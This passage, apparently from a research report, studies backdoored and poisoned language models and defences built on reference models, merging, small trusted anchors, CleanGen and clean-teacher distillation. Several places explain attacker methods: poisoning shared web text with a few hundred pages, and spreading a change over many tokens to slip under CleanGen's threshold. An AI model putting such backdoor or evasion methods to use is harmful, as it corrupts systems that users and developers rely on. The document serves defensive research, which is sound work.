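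Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if their failures were independent (127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*, 2026). One Virginia program failed 2,297 times and one California program failed 936 times. They failed together on 325 inputs, compared with about two expected if their failures were unrelated.

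About half of the faults occurred in more than one program, and all the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed involved programs from both universities. Four programs, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but not always on a computer with limited precision. The students had apparently found the same parts of the problem difficult, rather than copying one another. Some proponents of the method disputed the experiment, as Knight and Leveson relate in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. In the original paper, they concluded only that voting may still help, but less than a calculation that assumes independence would predict.

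In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the screening. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with an expected 115. The most common mistake was to compute the circle that passes through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them.

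Having programs vote in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But a single program with 10,469 failures accounted for more than half of the original average, and the other two programs in its group could usually outvote it. The worst groups still failed 419 times, barely fewer than the 429 failures of an individual program at the 95th percentile. Voting therefore removed one program's unusual faults but not the fault that many programs shared, and a pooled reference should behave similarly.

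### Language models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Among 349 models on another, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

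Using models from different companies lowered agreement only a little. Two models from the same company agreed about two percentage points more often on the first leaderboard and seven points more often on the second, where a shared architecture added another eight. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for shared companies and architectures. A developer who picks the best available models as references may therefore end up with especially similar faults among them.

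Votes among models show what this similarity costs. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. They treated each vote as the result of a hidden score and estimated how closely two models' scores moved together when the correct answer was the same. Across open-weight models from different families, the correlation was about 0.6. Their formula for the error of an unlimited number of voters, each with accuracy $p$ and pairwise correlation $\rho$, is

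$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $p=0.8$ and $\rho=0.6$, the vote is wrong about 14% of the time, while a single model is wrong 20% of the time.

Other tasks give a similar picture:

- **Rough numerical estimates.** *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between different models' errors. At that level, 30 estimates are worth about 1.65 independent ones.
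- **Law.** In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model knew the answer to 98.4% of the questions, but models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.
- **Programming.** Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested 12 models on 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independence would have allowed. The share fell below 30% when all the programs came from one model.

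These studies counted wrong answers, not hidden dispositions. Models probably share many errors because a question is hard or a wrong option looks plausible. A planted loyalty comes from an attacker's tampering, and tampering with one company's fine-tuning data does not automatically affect another company's model. The studies are better evidence about unintended biases, which models absorb from their training text. For planted dispositions, it matters more whether the references share the material that the attacker altered.

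### Text, base models and teachers in common

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI models to build and test software, says different vendor labels are weak evidence that models are independent. Companies train on overlapping public text, start from the same base models and use the same tests to decide whether a model is good enough.

A shared base model is the clearest common cause of failure, because every reference model trained from it starts with the same weights. The base can be a problem even without a planted backdoor. *Backdoor Vectors* (2025) cites evidence that ordinary pretrained models can have "inherent triggers", natural weaknesses that work like backdoors.

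Models with different architectures and from different companies can still be related through distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. Models that learn from the same model may share its dispositions, since generated text can pass on a preference that it never mentions. These relationships are not always public. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though they knew of no publicly stated relationship between the models. A developer who used both as independent references would be taking a considerable risk, even though the match doesn't prove a common origin.

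Web text is the hardest common cause of failure to avoid, and poisoning it may take surprisingly few documents. Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. The usual amount of training text was about 20 tokens per parameter, and the datasets ranged from 6 billion tokens, half the usual amount for the smallest model, to 260 billion. Each dataset had 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through it, each containing some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then random tokens. They trained every configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

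With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, even though those documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. With 100, the attack failed. Success therefore depended on the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the training data. The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to obey harmful requests containing a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

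Shared web text is a more serious common cause of failure because the number of poisoned documents needed for a backdoor is nearly constant across dataset sizes. The same few hundred pages could backdoor both a small model and a large one if both developers collected them. If the number had to grow with the dataset, an attack large enough for a small reference model might fail on a larger one. Filtering would remove some of the pages, but an attacker could publish more. If each developer kept a random tenth of what it found, 2,500 poisoned pages would leave about 250 in each dataset.

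The experiment does not show that anyone has done this to several real models. Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and Souly and colleagues note that more complex behaviours might need more documents. They also did not test whether the backdoors from their main experiment survive realistic safety training.

### An average of weights as the reference

All the pooling rules in the previous section combine models' probabilities. A developer can instead average the models' weights, which produces a single network that takes no more memory or time to run than one reference model. Researchers call this a model soup.

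Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2024), in *SALSA*, used a soup as the reference in reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned two copies of the same pretrained model on the same data, with different random seeds, and averaged the results:

$$\theta_{\text{soup}}=\tfrac{1}{2}\theta_1+\tfrac{1}{2}\theta_2$$

The policy started from the first copy, and the KL penalty pulled it towards the soup, the average of the two copies' weights. The soup earned a higher reward than either copy before any reinforcement learning, so the penalty pulled the policy towards a better model.

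GPT-4-Turbo compared SALSA with ordinary training for Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B on three sets of instructions. With a tie counted as half a win, SALSA won between 50.7% and 57.2% of the comparisons. The gains were small, and ties were common. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, for example, the Llama model trained with SALSA won 102 comparisons, lost 62 and tied 335. Adding a third model to the soup improved the results further. Penalising the policy separately for its divergence from each model in the original two-model soup did not beat ordinary training.

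SALSA also needed a much weaker penalty, with $\beta=0.01$ instead of 0.2. With a large $\beta$, responses shrank towards zero length, because an empty response had no tokens to penalise. Chegini and colleagues call this the "KL-Hack" and leave it unsolved. It plausibly happens because the policy starts out different from the soup, so each token carries a penalty from the first step, whereas in ordinary training the policy starts equal to its reference. The silent teacher in Cohen and colleagues' experiment kept its divergence low in a similar way. The soup did make the weak penalty workable, since ordinary training at $\beta=0.01$ produced gibberish.

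SALSA was designed to improve training, and its published version would provide very little protection against an untrusted model. The two copies had the same ancestor and were trained on the same data, so a fault in the ancestor or the data would affect both. The policy also started from one of the copies and could inherit a backdoor from it. Even if the soup, the average of the two copies' weights, were clean, it would not remove a backdoor whose trigger never appeared in training.

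### Merging models to weaken a backdoor

Starting the policy from the average would avoid the second problem, because averaging changes the weights themselves. Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, tested this kind of averaging as a defence, without any further training. They planted five backdoors in separate copies of BERT, a small language model, that classified film reviews as positive or negative. A text with the right trigger made a backdoored model call a positive review negative. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded:

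| Trigger | Backdoored model | Averaged with one clean model | Average of all five backdoored models | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100% | 59.3% | 17.3% | 8.6% |
| Inserted sentence | 100% | 34.7% | 4.0% | 3.8% |
| Sentence structure | 95.7% | 38.5% | 20.6% | 16.8% |
| Substituted synonyms | 97.9% | 66.1% | 37.2% | 21.5% |
| Words typical of negative reviews | 81.5% | 58.0% | 48.6% | 41.4% |

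The clean model's attack success rate is above zero because it misclassifies some of the altered reviews even without a backdoor. Averaging five backdoored models worked better than averaging one backdoored model with a clean one, because each backdoor was in only one model and its weight fell to a fifth instead of a half. Accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed at about 93%. Results on other tasks varied. When the five were averaged with a clean model, average attack success fell from 91% to 2.8% for news topics, but only from 97% to 50.5% for offensive language, where a clean model's rate was already 42.4%.

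Merging can also spread a backdoor. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks in which someone contributes one compromised model and the merged model inherits its backdoor. How developers merge may explain part of the difference. To combine several skills, they often add the changes from each tuning run to the base model. They may give each change more weight than an average would, so the backdoor keeps more of its strength. An attacker who expects the merge can also design a backdoor to survive it.

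### Why averaging needs a common ancestor

Two networks that start from different random weights may learn the same feature in different units. For example, the fifth unit in a layer might respond to negation in one network and to place names in the other. Averaging their weights then mixes unrelated functions, and the result usually works badly. Fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model mostly avoid this because each unit starts with the same role in every copy.

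Zhu and colleagues call this result approximate linearity. If two models are tuned from the same pretrained checkpoint, averaging their weights produces a model whose internal activations are close to the average of theirs. The bound on the error grows with the square of the distance between the two sets of weights, so averaging can be less reliable after long or very different tuning runs, even when the models share a checkpoint.

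The ancestor also determines what averaging can remove. Write each model's weights as those of the ancestor plus the changes from its own tuning run, $\theta_i=\theta_0+\Delta_i$. The average of $n$ models is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\theta_i=\theta_0+\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\Delta_i$$

Averaging the weights of $n$ models tuned from the same ancestor shrinks a change that only one run made to $1/n$ of its size, but keeps the ancestor's weights in full. A backdoor from one poisoned tuning run therefore weakens, while one from pretraining stays unless the tuning runs disturb it. A backdoor that every run learned from the same poisoned data also stays, because averaging nearly identical changes leaves them nearly unchanged. Averaging works only with closely related models, which are the most likely to share a fault.

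### The cost of more independent references

Pooling probabilities doesn't require the reference models to share a common ancestor, so they can differ much more. A developer could use models that began from different random weights, learned from separate datasets and came from different organisations. Separate data matters most, because a model that starts from different weights can still learn from the same poisoned page. One reference might learn only from web text collected before a certain date, which would exclude pages an attacker published later, while another might learn from licensed books.

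In the opening example, suppose the chance of the common cause is halved to 2.5% while each model's total risk stays at 10%. The risk of a bad majority of three then falls from 5.8% to 4.1%, which is lower than adding references alone could bring it. Knight and Leveson made a similar point about hardware, where engineers look for common failures and change the designs to avoid them, rather than relying on chance to make the designs different.

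Pretraining separate reference models is expensive. Shape of Code notes that writing $N$ independent versions of a program costs roughly $N$ times as much as writing one. The same is true of pretraining, and each pretraining run costs far more than the second fine-tuning run that SALSA needed. Using other companies' existing models saves that money, but the developer then has to trust what those companies disclose about their data and teachers.

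Independent models also overlap less. This would make the consensus sampling of Kalai and colleagues abstain more often, and it would make a training loss with several references harder to keep stable.

A developer can check for some of this dependence by comparing the references' errors, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends repeating the comparison whenever a model changes. A strong correlation is a good reason to reject the pair. A low correlation is weaker evidence for accepting it, because a backdoor in both models would produce no errors on a test that does not contain its trigger.

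## Can a smaller trusted model anchor a larger one?

A developer can anchor a large policy to a smaller trusted model, but the penalty then discourages the large model's extra skill as well as its misconduct. No experiment described here tests that arrangement directly. Researchers have instead trained policies against references of the same size or larger. They have also used small models in other ways, such as adjusting a large model's probabilities during generation or serving as the teacher in training that removes its backdoor.

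### Why a small model might deserve more trust

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) give the main argument in *Purifying Large Language Models by Ensembling a Small Language Model*. Nobody can vet all the text that a large model learns from, but a developer could thoroughly check part of a trusted source, such as Wikipedia. That much text is only enough for a small model. At the usual 20 training tokens per parameter, a 1-billion-parameter model needs 20 billion tokens, and a 70-billion-parameter model needs 1.4 trillion.

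Testing a small model also takes less computation. This helps detect dispositions that show on ordinary prompts, but helps much less with backdoors. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token triggers, which is too many to try on a model of any size.

A model's small size is not enough reason to trust it. A few hundred poisoned documents can backdoor both small and large models, and many small models were trained on the outputs of larger ones. Li, Liu and colleagues concede that most public small models are trained on much the same web text as large ones. They did not train a vetted model themselves, because of the expense. The case for trusting a small model therefore depends on a record of what it was trained on.

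The coverage condition also applies to a small anchor, so even a perfectly clean one can directly protect only against dispositions that appear on the training prompts.

### The cost in capability

Suppose a small anchor gives the correct answer to a hard question a probability of 0.001. A policy that always gives this answer has a divergence from the anchor of $\log(1/0.001)=6.9$ nats. If the anchor gives a bad response a probability of 0.000001, a policy that always gives that response has a divergence of 13.8 nats. The bad response is a thousand times less likely under the anchor, but the divergence is only twice as large. A limit of 6.9 nats per response, just enough to allow the correct answer every time, would also allow the bad response 55% of the time.

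A penalty behaves similarly. If the correct answer earns one more unit of reward than a wrong one, the formula for the optimal policy requires $\beta$ to be about 0.087 or lower for the policy to be right 99% of the time. At that setting, the probability of the bad response reaches 50% if the reward model mistakenly scores it 1.2 units above the alternatives. If the reward model scores them all equally, that probability stays at one in a million.

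A small anchor can therefore protect well against a disposition that the reward ignores, such as a habit that raters don't notice, but much less well against one that the reward favours. It can also suppress skills that the reward ignores. If raters can't tell the correct answer from a plausible wrong one, ideal training brings the probability of the correct answer down to 0.1%, however reliably the large model gave it before. This happens because the penalty depends only on probabilities, and the anchor assigns low probabilities to unfamiliar skills as well as unfamiliar misconduct.

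Sometimes the penalty is larger for a skill than for a harmful behavior. A small model may often write insecure code because it is a poor programmer, and hardly ever write the expert version. The penalty also depends on length. If the anchor gives each token 10% less probability than the policy does, a 1,000-token solution incurs a penalty of 105 nats, while one short harmful command might incur 14.

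Cha and Cho found a related drawback in compact models distilled from larger ones. Distillation tends to keep common behaviours and lose rare ones. In a toy problem whose true distribution had eight clusters, they trained models to favour one target cluster, starting either from a model that covered six clusters or from a distilled one that covered three or four. They made a similar comparison with SmolLM2 language models. Aligning the compact model gave lower reward than aligning the fuller model first and distilling it afterwards.

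That result doesn't isolate the anchor's effect, because the small model was also the starting policy. A large policy with a small anchor would do somewhat better because it could still produce the rare good responses itself. Those responses would enter the training data, but the penalty would discourage them.

### References that differ from the starting model

The clearest test of DPO with an outside reference is Liu, Liu and Cohan's *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024). They trained two 7-billion-parameter policies, a Mistral model and Tulu 2, which is built on Llama 2. They trained each policy with three references in turn: its own starting model, a stronger Mistral model of the same size, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. The table gives the best AlpacaEval 2 score for each combination across the values of $\beta$ they tried.

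| Policy | Before DPO | Own starting model as reference | Stronger Mistral as reference | Llama 3 70B as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 7.57 | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| Tulu 2 7B | 8.50 | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

A stronger reference helped only in the two pairings from related model families. Liu, Liu and Cohan suggest that a reference has to be compatible with the policy, although two policies and two outside references are too few to settle this. In the mismatched pairing of Tulu and Mistral, the policy's output degenerated at every $\beta$ of 0.1 or below, and at higher values the policy scored worse than before training.

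The successful pairings also worked best with a much stronger pull toward the reference, at $\beta=1$ instead of 0.01 or 0.02. The Mistral policy scored almost the same as its reference, which scores 20.55 by itself. That is a good outcome when the reference is the better model, but the same pull toward a weaker reference might limit the policy's score.

Training can be stable. Wu and Echarghaoui found that runs with a single reference were steadier than runs that combined several, even though the references came from five model families. They divided each log-probability by the length of the response, which keeps long responses from producing very large log-ratios. This may explain why their runs avoided the collapse that Liu, Liu and Cohan saw. However, none of Wu and Echarghaoui's references was smaller than the policy.

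*Pre-DPO* (2025) runs preference training once, then uses the resulting model as the reference for a second run. This is meant to give more weight to the preference pairs the model can still learn from. Because the reference is trained from the starting model, it isn't independent of that model.

*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that a better reference makes training more stable and raises performance overall, but the training signal still fades too early wherever the reference ranks the worse response above the better one. A small anchor would probably misrank many of the pairs that take skill to judge. If it made the better response 1,000 times less likely than the worse one, and a large policy began by rating them equally likely, then at $\beta=0.5$ the factor that scales the update would start at 3% instead of the usual 50%. The paper's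 remedy makes the size of the update depend on the policy's own ranking. That would fix this problem, but it would also weaken the trusted anchor's influence, which is why a developer chose it.

Small and large models may also use different tokenisers (the programs that split text into tokens), as Tulu 2 and Llama 3 do. DPO can handle this because it needs only the probability of each whole response. The usual penalty in reinforcement learning compares two probabilities for the same token, so reinforcement learning needs either a shared tokeniser or a single penalty for the whole response. Li, Liu and colleagues point out that the developer of a large model can train a small one with a matching tokeniser fairly cheaply.

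Reinforcement learning is also harder when the policy and anchor start far apart. At $\beta=0.1$, the 105 nats in the long-solution example become a penalty of more than 10 units of reward before training has changed anything. The policy can reduce this penalty most quickly by writing less, which is how responses shrank to nothing in the experiments with averaged weights. A developer can lower $\beta$, but this weakens the protection. Clipping, as in MRPO, would limit the initial penalty but return control to the untrusted starting model.

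### Adding a small model's tuning to a large model

A small model can also influence a large one without any penalty. At each token, the developer adds the difference between a tuned and an untuned small model to the large model's log-probabilities:

$$\log\tilde{\pi}=\log\pi_{\text{large}}+\left(\log\pi_{\text{small, tuned}}-\log\pi_{\text{small, untuned}}\right)+\text{constant}$$

*An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) derives emulated fine-tuning from the rearranged formula behind DPO, which recovers a reward from the log-ratio of a tuned model's probabilities to those of its reference. The method takes this reward from a small tuned model and its untuned version, then applies it to a large untuned model, which becomes the reference.

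In tests on the Llama and Falcon families, using a larger untuned model mostly improved factual accuracy, while tuning at a larger scale mostly improved helpfulness. The sum therefore retains the large model's knowledge, and it can retain that model's dispositions in the same way.

Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, used the same sum to steer the untuned 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 with a 7-billion-parameter pair. This closed 88% of the gap between the untuned large model and its official chat version, averaged over five measures. On prompts designed to elicit hateful text, toxic output fell from 67% to zero. Results were weaker on harder skills. The combination solved 32% of school maths problems, compared with 52% for the chat version. With a small model tuned for programming, the combination solved 71% of programming problems within ten attempts, compared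 with 89% for a large model tuned directly and 69% for the small model alone.

The arithmetic applies to every prompt during generation, so it avoids the coverage condition. Suppose a trigger makes the large model misbehave 99% of the time, and the small models have no backdoor. If tuning left the small model's preference between the good and bad responses unchanged, the two small models' terms cancel, and the combination still misbehaves 99% of the time. If tuning made the bad response 100 times less likely relative to the good one in the small model, the combination's rate falls to about 50%.

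A developer can strengthen the effect by multiplying the difference by a factor $\lambda$. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) prove in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* that, for a model and its own tuned version, this is equivalent to retraining with the penalty weight $\beta/\lambda$ around the same reference. Doubling the difference would bring the 50% in the example down to 1%. But where the small models agree, the difference is zero and $\lambda$ has no effect, so a planted preference between two similar products would probably survive. Large values of $\lambda$ also damage the text. In one example, a 7-billion-parameter model's reply began to lose coherence at $\lambda=10$.

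Running three models takes a lot of compute, even though two of them are small. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) instead trained one model to match such a combination, which they built from two reasoning models of the same size. Doing this with a small trusted pair would save compute at deployment, but the coverage condition would apply again.

Both versions of the arithmetic need a shared vocabulary. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes this requirement by converting next-token predictions into next-byte predictions. A tuned and an untuned version of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 could then steer Llama-3.1-8B, and the steered model consistently outperformed both the untuned Llama and the small tuned model.

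### Averaging with a small clean model

Averaging the log-probabilities gives the small model's own probabilities more influence. Li, Liu and colleagues give the large model a weight $\alpha$ and the small one $1-\alpha$, which amounts to a weighted geometric mean at each token. Suppose for simplicity that a response is a single token and $\alpha=0.4$. A bad response with a probability of 99% under the large model and one in a million under the small one ends up at 0.16%. A correct hard answer with probabilities of 99% and 0.1% ends up at 9%, so the method removes most of the skill along with most of the misconduct.

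The trade-off was milder in their experiments. They poisoned the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 with 300 items, each a question or phrase with an insulting reply, and averaged it with the ordinary 7-billion-parameter version. At $\alpha=0.4$, the model reproduced four-token runs from the insults 84% less often, and its accuracy on a test of logical reasoning fell from 40% to 35%. At $\alpha=0.2$, the insults almost vanished, but accuracy fell to 31%, not far above the small model's 27%. Averaging hardly reduced the model's ability to predict the last word of a passage, which both original models did about equally well.

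Performance suffered more when the size gap was wider. In a test of leaked personal data, Li, Liu and colleagues paired a Pythia model of 2.8 billion parameters with one of 160 million. At $\alpha=0.2$, leaks fell by 85%, but accuracy at predicting the last word dropped from 62% to 44%. None of the small models had vetted training data. They counted as clean only because the researchers had put the bad data into the large models.

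### Replacing suspect tokens

Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CleanGen*, change only the tokens on which two models disagree sharply. The method works as follows:

1. The suspect model writes four tokens.
2. A reference model computes the probability of each of them in a single pass.
3. For each token, the software divides the suspect model's probability by the reference's.
4. At the first token where this ratio is 20 or more, it discards that token and any after it, and inserts the reference model's choice instead.
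5. The suspect model continues from there.

The researchers tested CleanGen against five published backdoors in Alpaca and Vicuna models with 7 billion parameters. The table compares CleanGen with fine-pruning, an older defence that removes some of the weights and retrains the model on clean data.

| Backdoor | Effect | No defence | Fine-pruning | CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual prompt injection, sentiment | Slants the tone of answers | 35% | 12% | 2% |
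| Virtual prompt injection, code | Adds a planted line to code | 45% | 9% | 0% |
| AutoPoison | Favours a brand | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Chat Backdoor, several turns | Gives harmful answers | 65% | 2% | 2% |
| Chat Backdoor, one turn | Gives harmful answers | 77% | 11% | 3% |

CleanGen reduced response quality only slightly. No model's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of helpfulness, fell by more than 0.04 points, whereas fine-pruning lowered scores by between 0.9 and 2.3 points. Generation with CleanGen took 30% longer on average. On prompts without a trigger, CleanGen replaced fewer than 5% of tokens.

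The reference model did not have to be clean. When Li, Xu and colleagues used references with a backdoor from a different attack, the success rate stayed at 5% or below. The method fails if the same attacker has compromised both models, and they must share a tokeniser.

These references had 7 or 13 billion parameters, at least as many as the suspect models. A much smaller reference would probably trigger more false alarms. If the large model assigns 90% probability to the key token of a correct answer and the small one assigns it 4%, the ratio is above 20, and the small model's choice replaces the correct token.

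The threshold also lets some bad behaviour through. No probability can exceed 1, so the software never replaces a token to which the reference gives more than 5%. In the example of the two products, the probabilities are 90% and 50%, a ratio of only 1.8. AutoPoison was easier to catch, presumably because it mentioned a brand where an ordinary model seldom would. An attacker who knew about the defence could also spread the change over many tokens. Ten tokens that each have a ratio of 10 make a response 10 billion times as likely as under the reference, yet none of them reaches the threshold. A KL penalty would add up the log ratios of all ten. The five backdoors came from earlier papers, so their designers had no reason to spread the change this way.

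### Distilling from a small clean teacher

CleanGen leaves the backdoor in the weights. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation*, tried to remove it by training the large model to imitate a small clean one. Their method, W2SDefense, first fine-tunes all the weights of a small teacher, usually BERT, on clean examples of a task. The poisoned large model then trains on the same examples with LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that learns a small correction to the weights. Its loss has three parts:

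- **Correct answers.** The ordinary supervised loss on the clean labels.
- **Output distillation.** The forward KL divergence from the teacher's output probabilities to the student's.
- **Feature alignment.** The squared distance between the two models' final internal activations, after an extra layer has given them the same dimensions.

The main tests used text classification with poisoned versions of Llama 3, Vicuna and Qwen 2.5. Each entry below gives the attack's average success rate across the three models after ordinary LoRA training on clean data, followed by the average after W2SDefense.

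| Trigger | Film reviews | Product reviews | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare characters | 97% → 5% | 95% → 6% | 93% → 8% |
| Inserted sentence | 91% → 10% | 94% → 11% | 94% → 17% |
| Sentence structure | 20% → 16% | 20% → 14% | 89% → 34% |

Accuracy on clean text was at most three points lower than with ordinary LoRA training, and in some cases it was higher. The method was least effective against the sentence-structure trigger in news, where the attack still succeeded 47% of the time in Vicuna. In a summarization test with Qwen 2.5, the method cut the attack success rate from 96% to 0.2%. It worked about equally well on Qwen models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

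Zhao and colleagues then measured how much each part of the loss contributed, using the inserted sentence and film reviews. The supervised loss alone left success rates of 83% to 100% in the three models. Adding only output distillation brought the rates to 69% to 91%, and adding only feature alignment brought them to 5% to 33%.

The coverage condition probably explains why output distillation had little effect, since the clean reviews contained no triggers. This result is the closest available evidence on using a small clean model as an anchor, and it suggests that moving a large model's outputs closer to the small model's would not remove a hidden backdoor. Matching internal activations apparently disturbs the backdoor even on prompts that do not trigger it, although Zhao and colleagues do not show how.

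W2SDefense also avoids most of the loss in capability, because a fine-tuned BERT can classify reviews nearly as well as a much larger model. Matching the activations of a small teacher might reduce capability far more on a task the teacher does badly, such as difficult programming. The tests included some mathematical reasoning, where the attack's success rate ended at about 3%, but most of the evidence comes from tasks that suit a small model.

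## Can curated data take the place of a reference model?

Curated data can replace part of what a reference model does. A supervised loss on chosen examples preserves a policy's ability to give the responses in those examples, but it barely penalises the policy for starting to give bad responses that the examples don't contain. Most of the experiments began with a well-behaved model, so they tested whether curated data preserves good dispositions, not whether it removes hidden bad ones.

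### A supervised loss as an anchor

The developer collects prompts with responses that people have checked, and adds the log-probability of those responses to the training objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{C}}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

$\mathcal{C}$ is the curated dataset. If $p(y \mid x)$ is the distribution of its responses to a prompt, then

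$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi)=-\sum_y p(y \mid x)\log\pi(y \mid x)-H(p)$$

The entropy $H(p)$ does not depend on the policy, so the added term equals the forward KL from the data to the policy, up to a constant. This term contains no reference model, so if people wrote all the responses, the penalty does not pull the policy toward any model's behavior.

The coverage condition still applies, because the loss acts only on the prompts in $\mathcal{C}$. But the developer can choose those prompts, including ones that no reward model can grade. Curated data therefore helps counter a planted preference for one of two similar products, which resets leave in place when the reward doesn't depend on it. If half of the curated answers recommend one product and half recommend the other, the ideal policy under the supervised loss recommends each half the time.

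### From InstructGPT to a theory of pessimism

OpenAI used a loss of this kind in 2022 for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF lowered the model's scores on some public language tests. They mixed in updates on pretraining text, which reversed much of the drop and worked better than increasing the KL weight. They also kept the KL penalty, and they chose the text to preserve skills rather than to set a standard of conduct.

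*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) later gave a theoretical reason to add such a loss. Many reward models can fit a finite set of human comparisons, and some of them give high scores to responses that nobody compared. So the researchers look for the policy that does best against an adversary. The adversary picks a reward model that fits the comparisons but otherwise gives the policy's responses as little reward as possible, relative to some baseline responses.

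Under certain conditions on the reward models, it makes no difference whether the policy or the adversary moves first. If the adversary moves first, the best reply is the familiar reweighted reference model. Writing the reward in terms of that policy, as DPO does, turns the whole problem into one loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\pi(y_{\text{base}} \mid x)\right]$$

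Here $y_{\text{base}}$ is a baseline response, usually the preferred one in a pair, and $\eta$ weights the adversary's pessimism. After the algebra, that pessimism reduces to the supervised loss.

A small example shows what the supervised loss adds. Three responses are possible, worth 1, 0.5 and 0, and the only comparison prefers the first to the second. DPO can minimise its loss by giving the second response zero probability, however it divides the rest between the other two. It may therefore raise the worthless third response from 10% under the reference to 50%. With the supervised loss, the policy puts all its probability on the first response. Moving references were meant to fix the same fault in DPO, the shift of probability to text outside the dataset.

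Liu, Lu and colleagues also prove that the gap between the trained policy and a good competing policy shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ comparisons, provided the comparisons cover the competing policy's responses. On two 7-billion-parameter chat models, the combined loss did better than DPO alone. But their supervised loss supplements an untrusted reference model rather than replacing it, because the reference stays in the DPO term and the theory considers only policies that never produce responses the reference cannot produce.

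### Dropping the reference model

Diffusion models produce an image, video or action by removing noise step by step. *Forward KL Regularized Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Policies* (2024) reports that forward KL worked better than reverse KL for diffusion models that control simulated robots. Ye, Zheng and colleagues then removed the reference model from training altogether in *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale* (2025).

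The argument against reverse KL would apply even to a reference that everyone trusted. As training pushes the policy toward higher reward, the policy produces half-finished images unlike anything in the reference's training data. Reverse KL then depends on the reference's estimates for those images, which are unreliable. In one run with a large penalty weight, the measured divergence stayed steady while the videos filled with noise. A loss on real data avoids this problem because it doesn't need estimates for unfamiliar outputs.

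Simply swapping the direction of the KL term would change the optimum, so Ye and colleagues also transform the reward:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[-e^{-(r-Z)/\beta}\right]-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi)$$

$Z$ is a constant that acts as an average reward. The solution is $\pi^* \propto p\,e^{r/\beta}$, the usual formula with the data in place of the reference model. Because the transformed reward is always negative, no score can make a response outside the data worthwhile.

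The researchers tested the method on video models of 2 and 14 billion parameters. Because a higher reward doesn't always mean a better video, fifteen researchers compared about 9,600 pairs of videos without knowing which method had made them. In all eight settings, they preferred the data-regularised model to both a model trained with reverse KL and one trained with no KL penalty, by margins of 3 to 13 percentage points. They did so even though the model with no penalty earned a higher reward in most settings. This is good evidence for the method's stability, although none of the models had a hidden disposition to test for.

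The working version of the method leaves out the theory's transform to keep rewards on a scale comparable with those of other methods. Without the transform, a high enough reward can pull the policy towards responses that never appear in the data.

### What data cannot forbid

Suppose the curated data give only good responses to some prompt, and the policy moves 1% of its probability to a bad one. The supervised loss rises by $-\log 0.99$, or 0.010 nats. Now suppose the anchor is instead a clean reference model that gives the bad response a probability of 0.000001. The reverse KL is

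$$0.01\log\frac{0.01}{0.000001}+0.99\log\frac{0.99}{0.999999}\approx 0.082\text{ nats}$$

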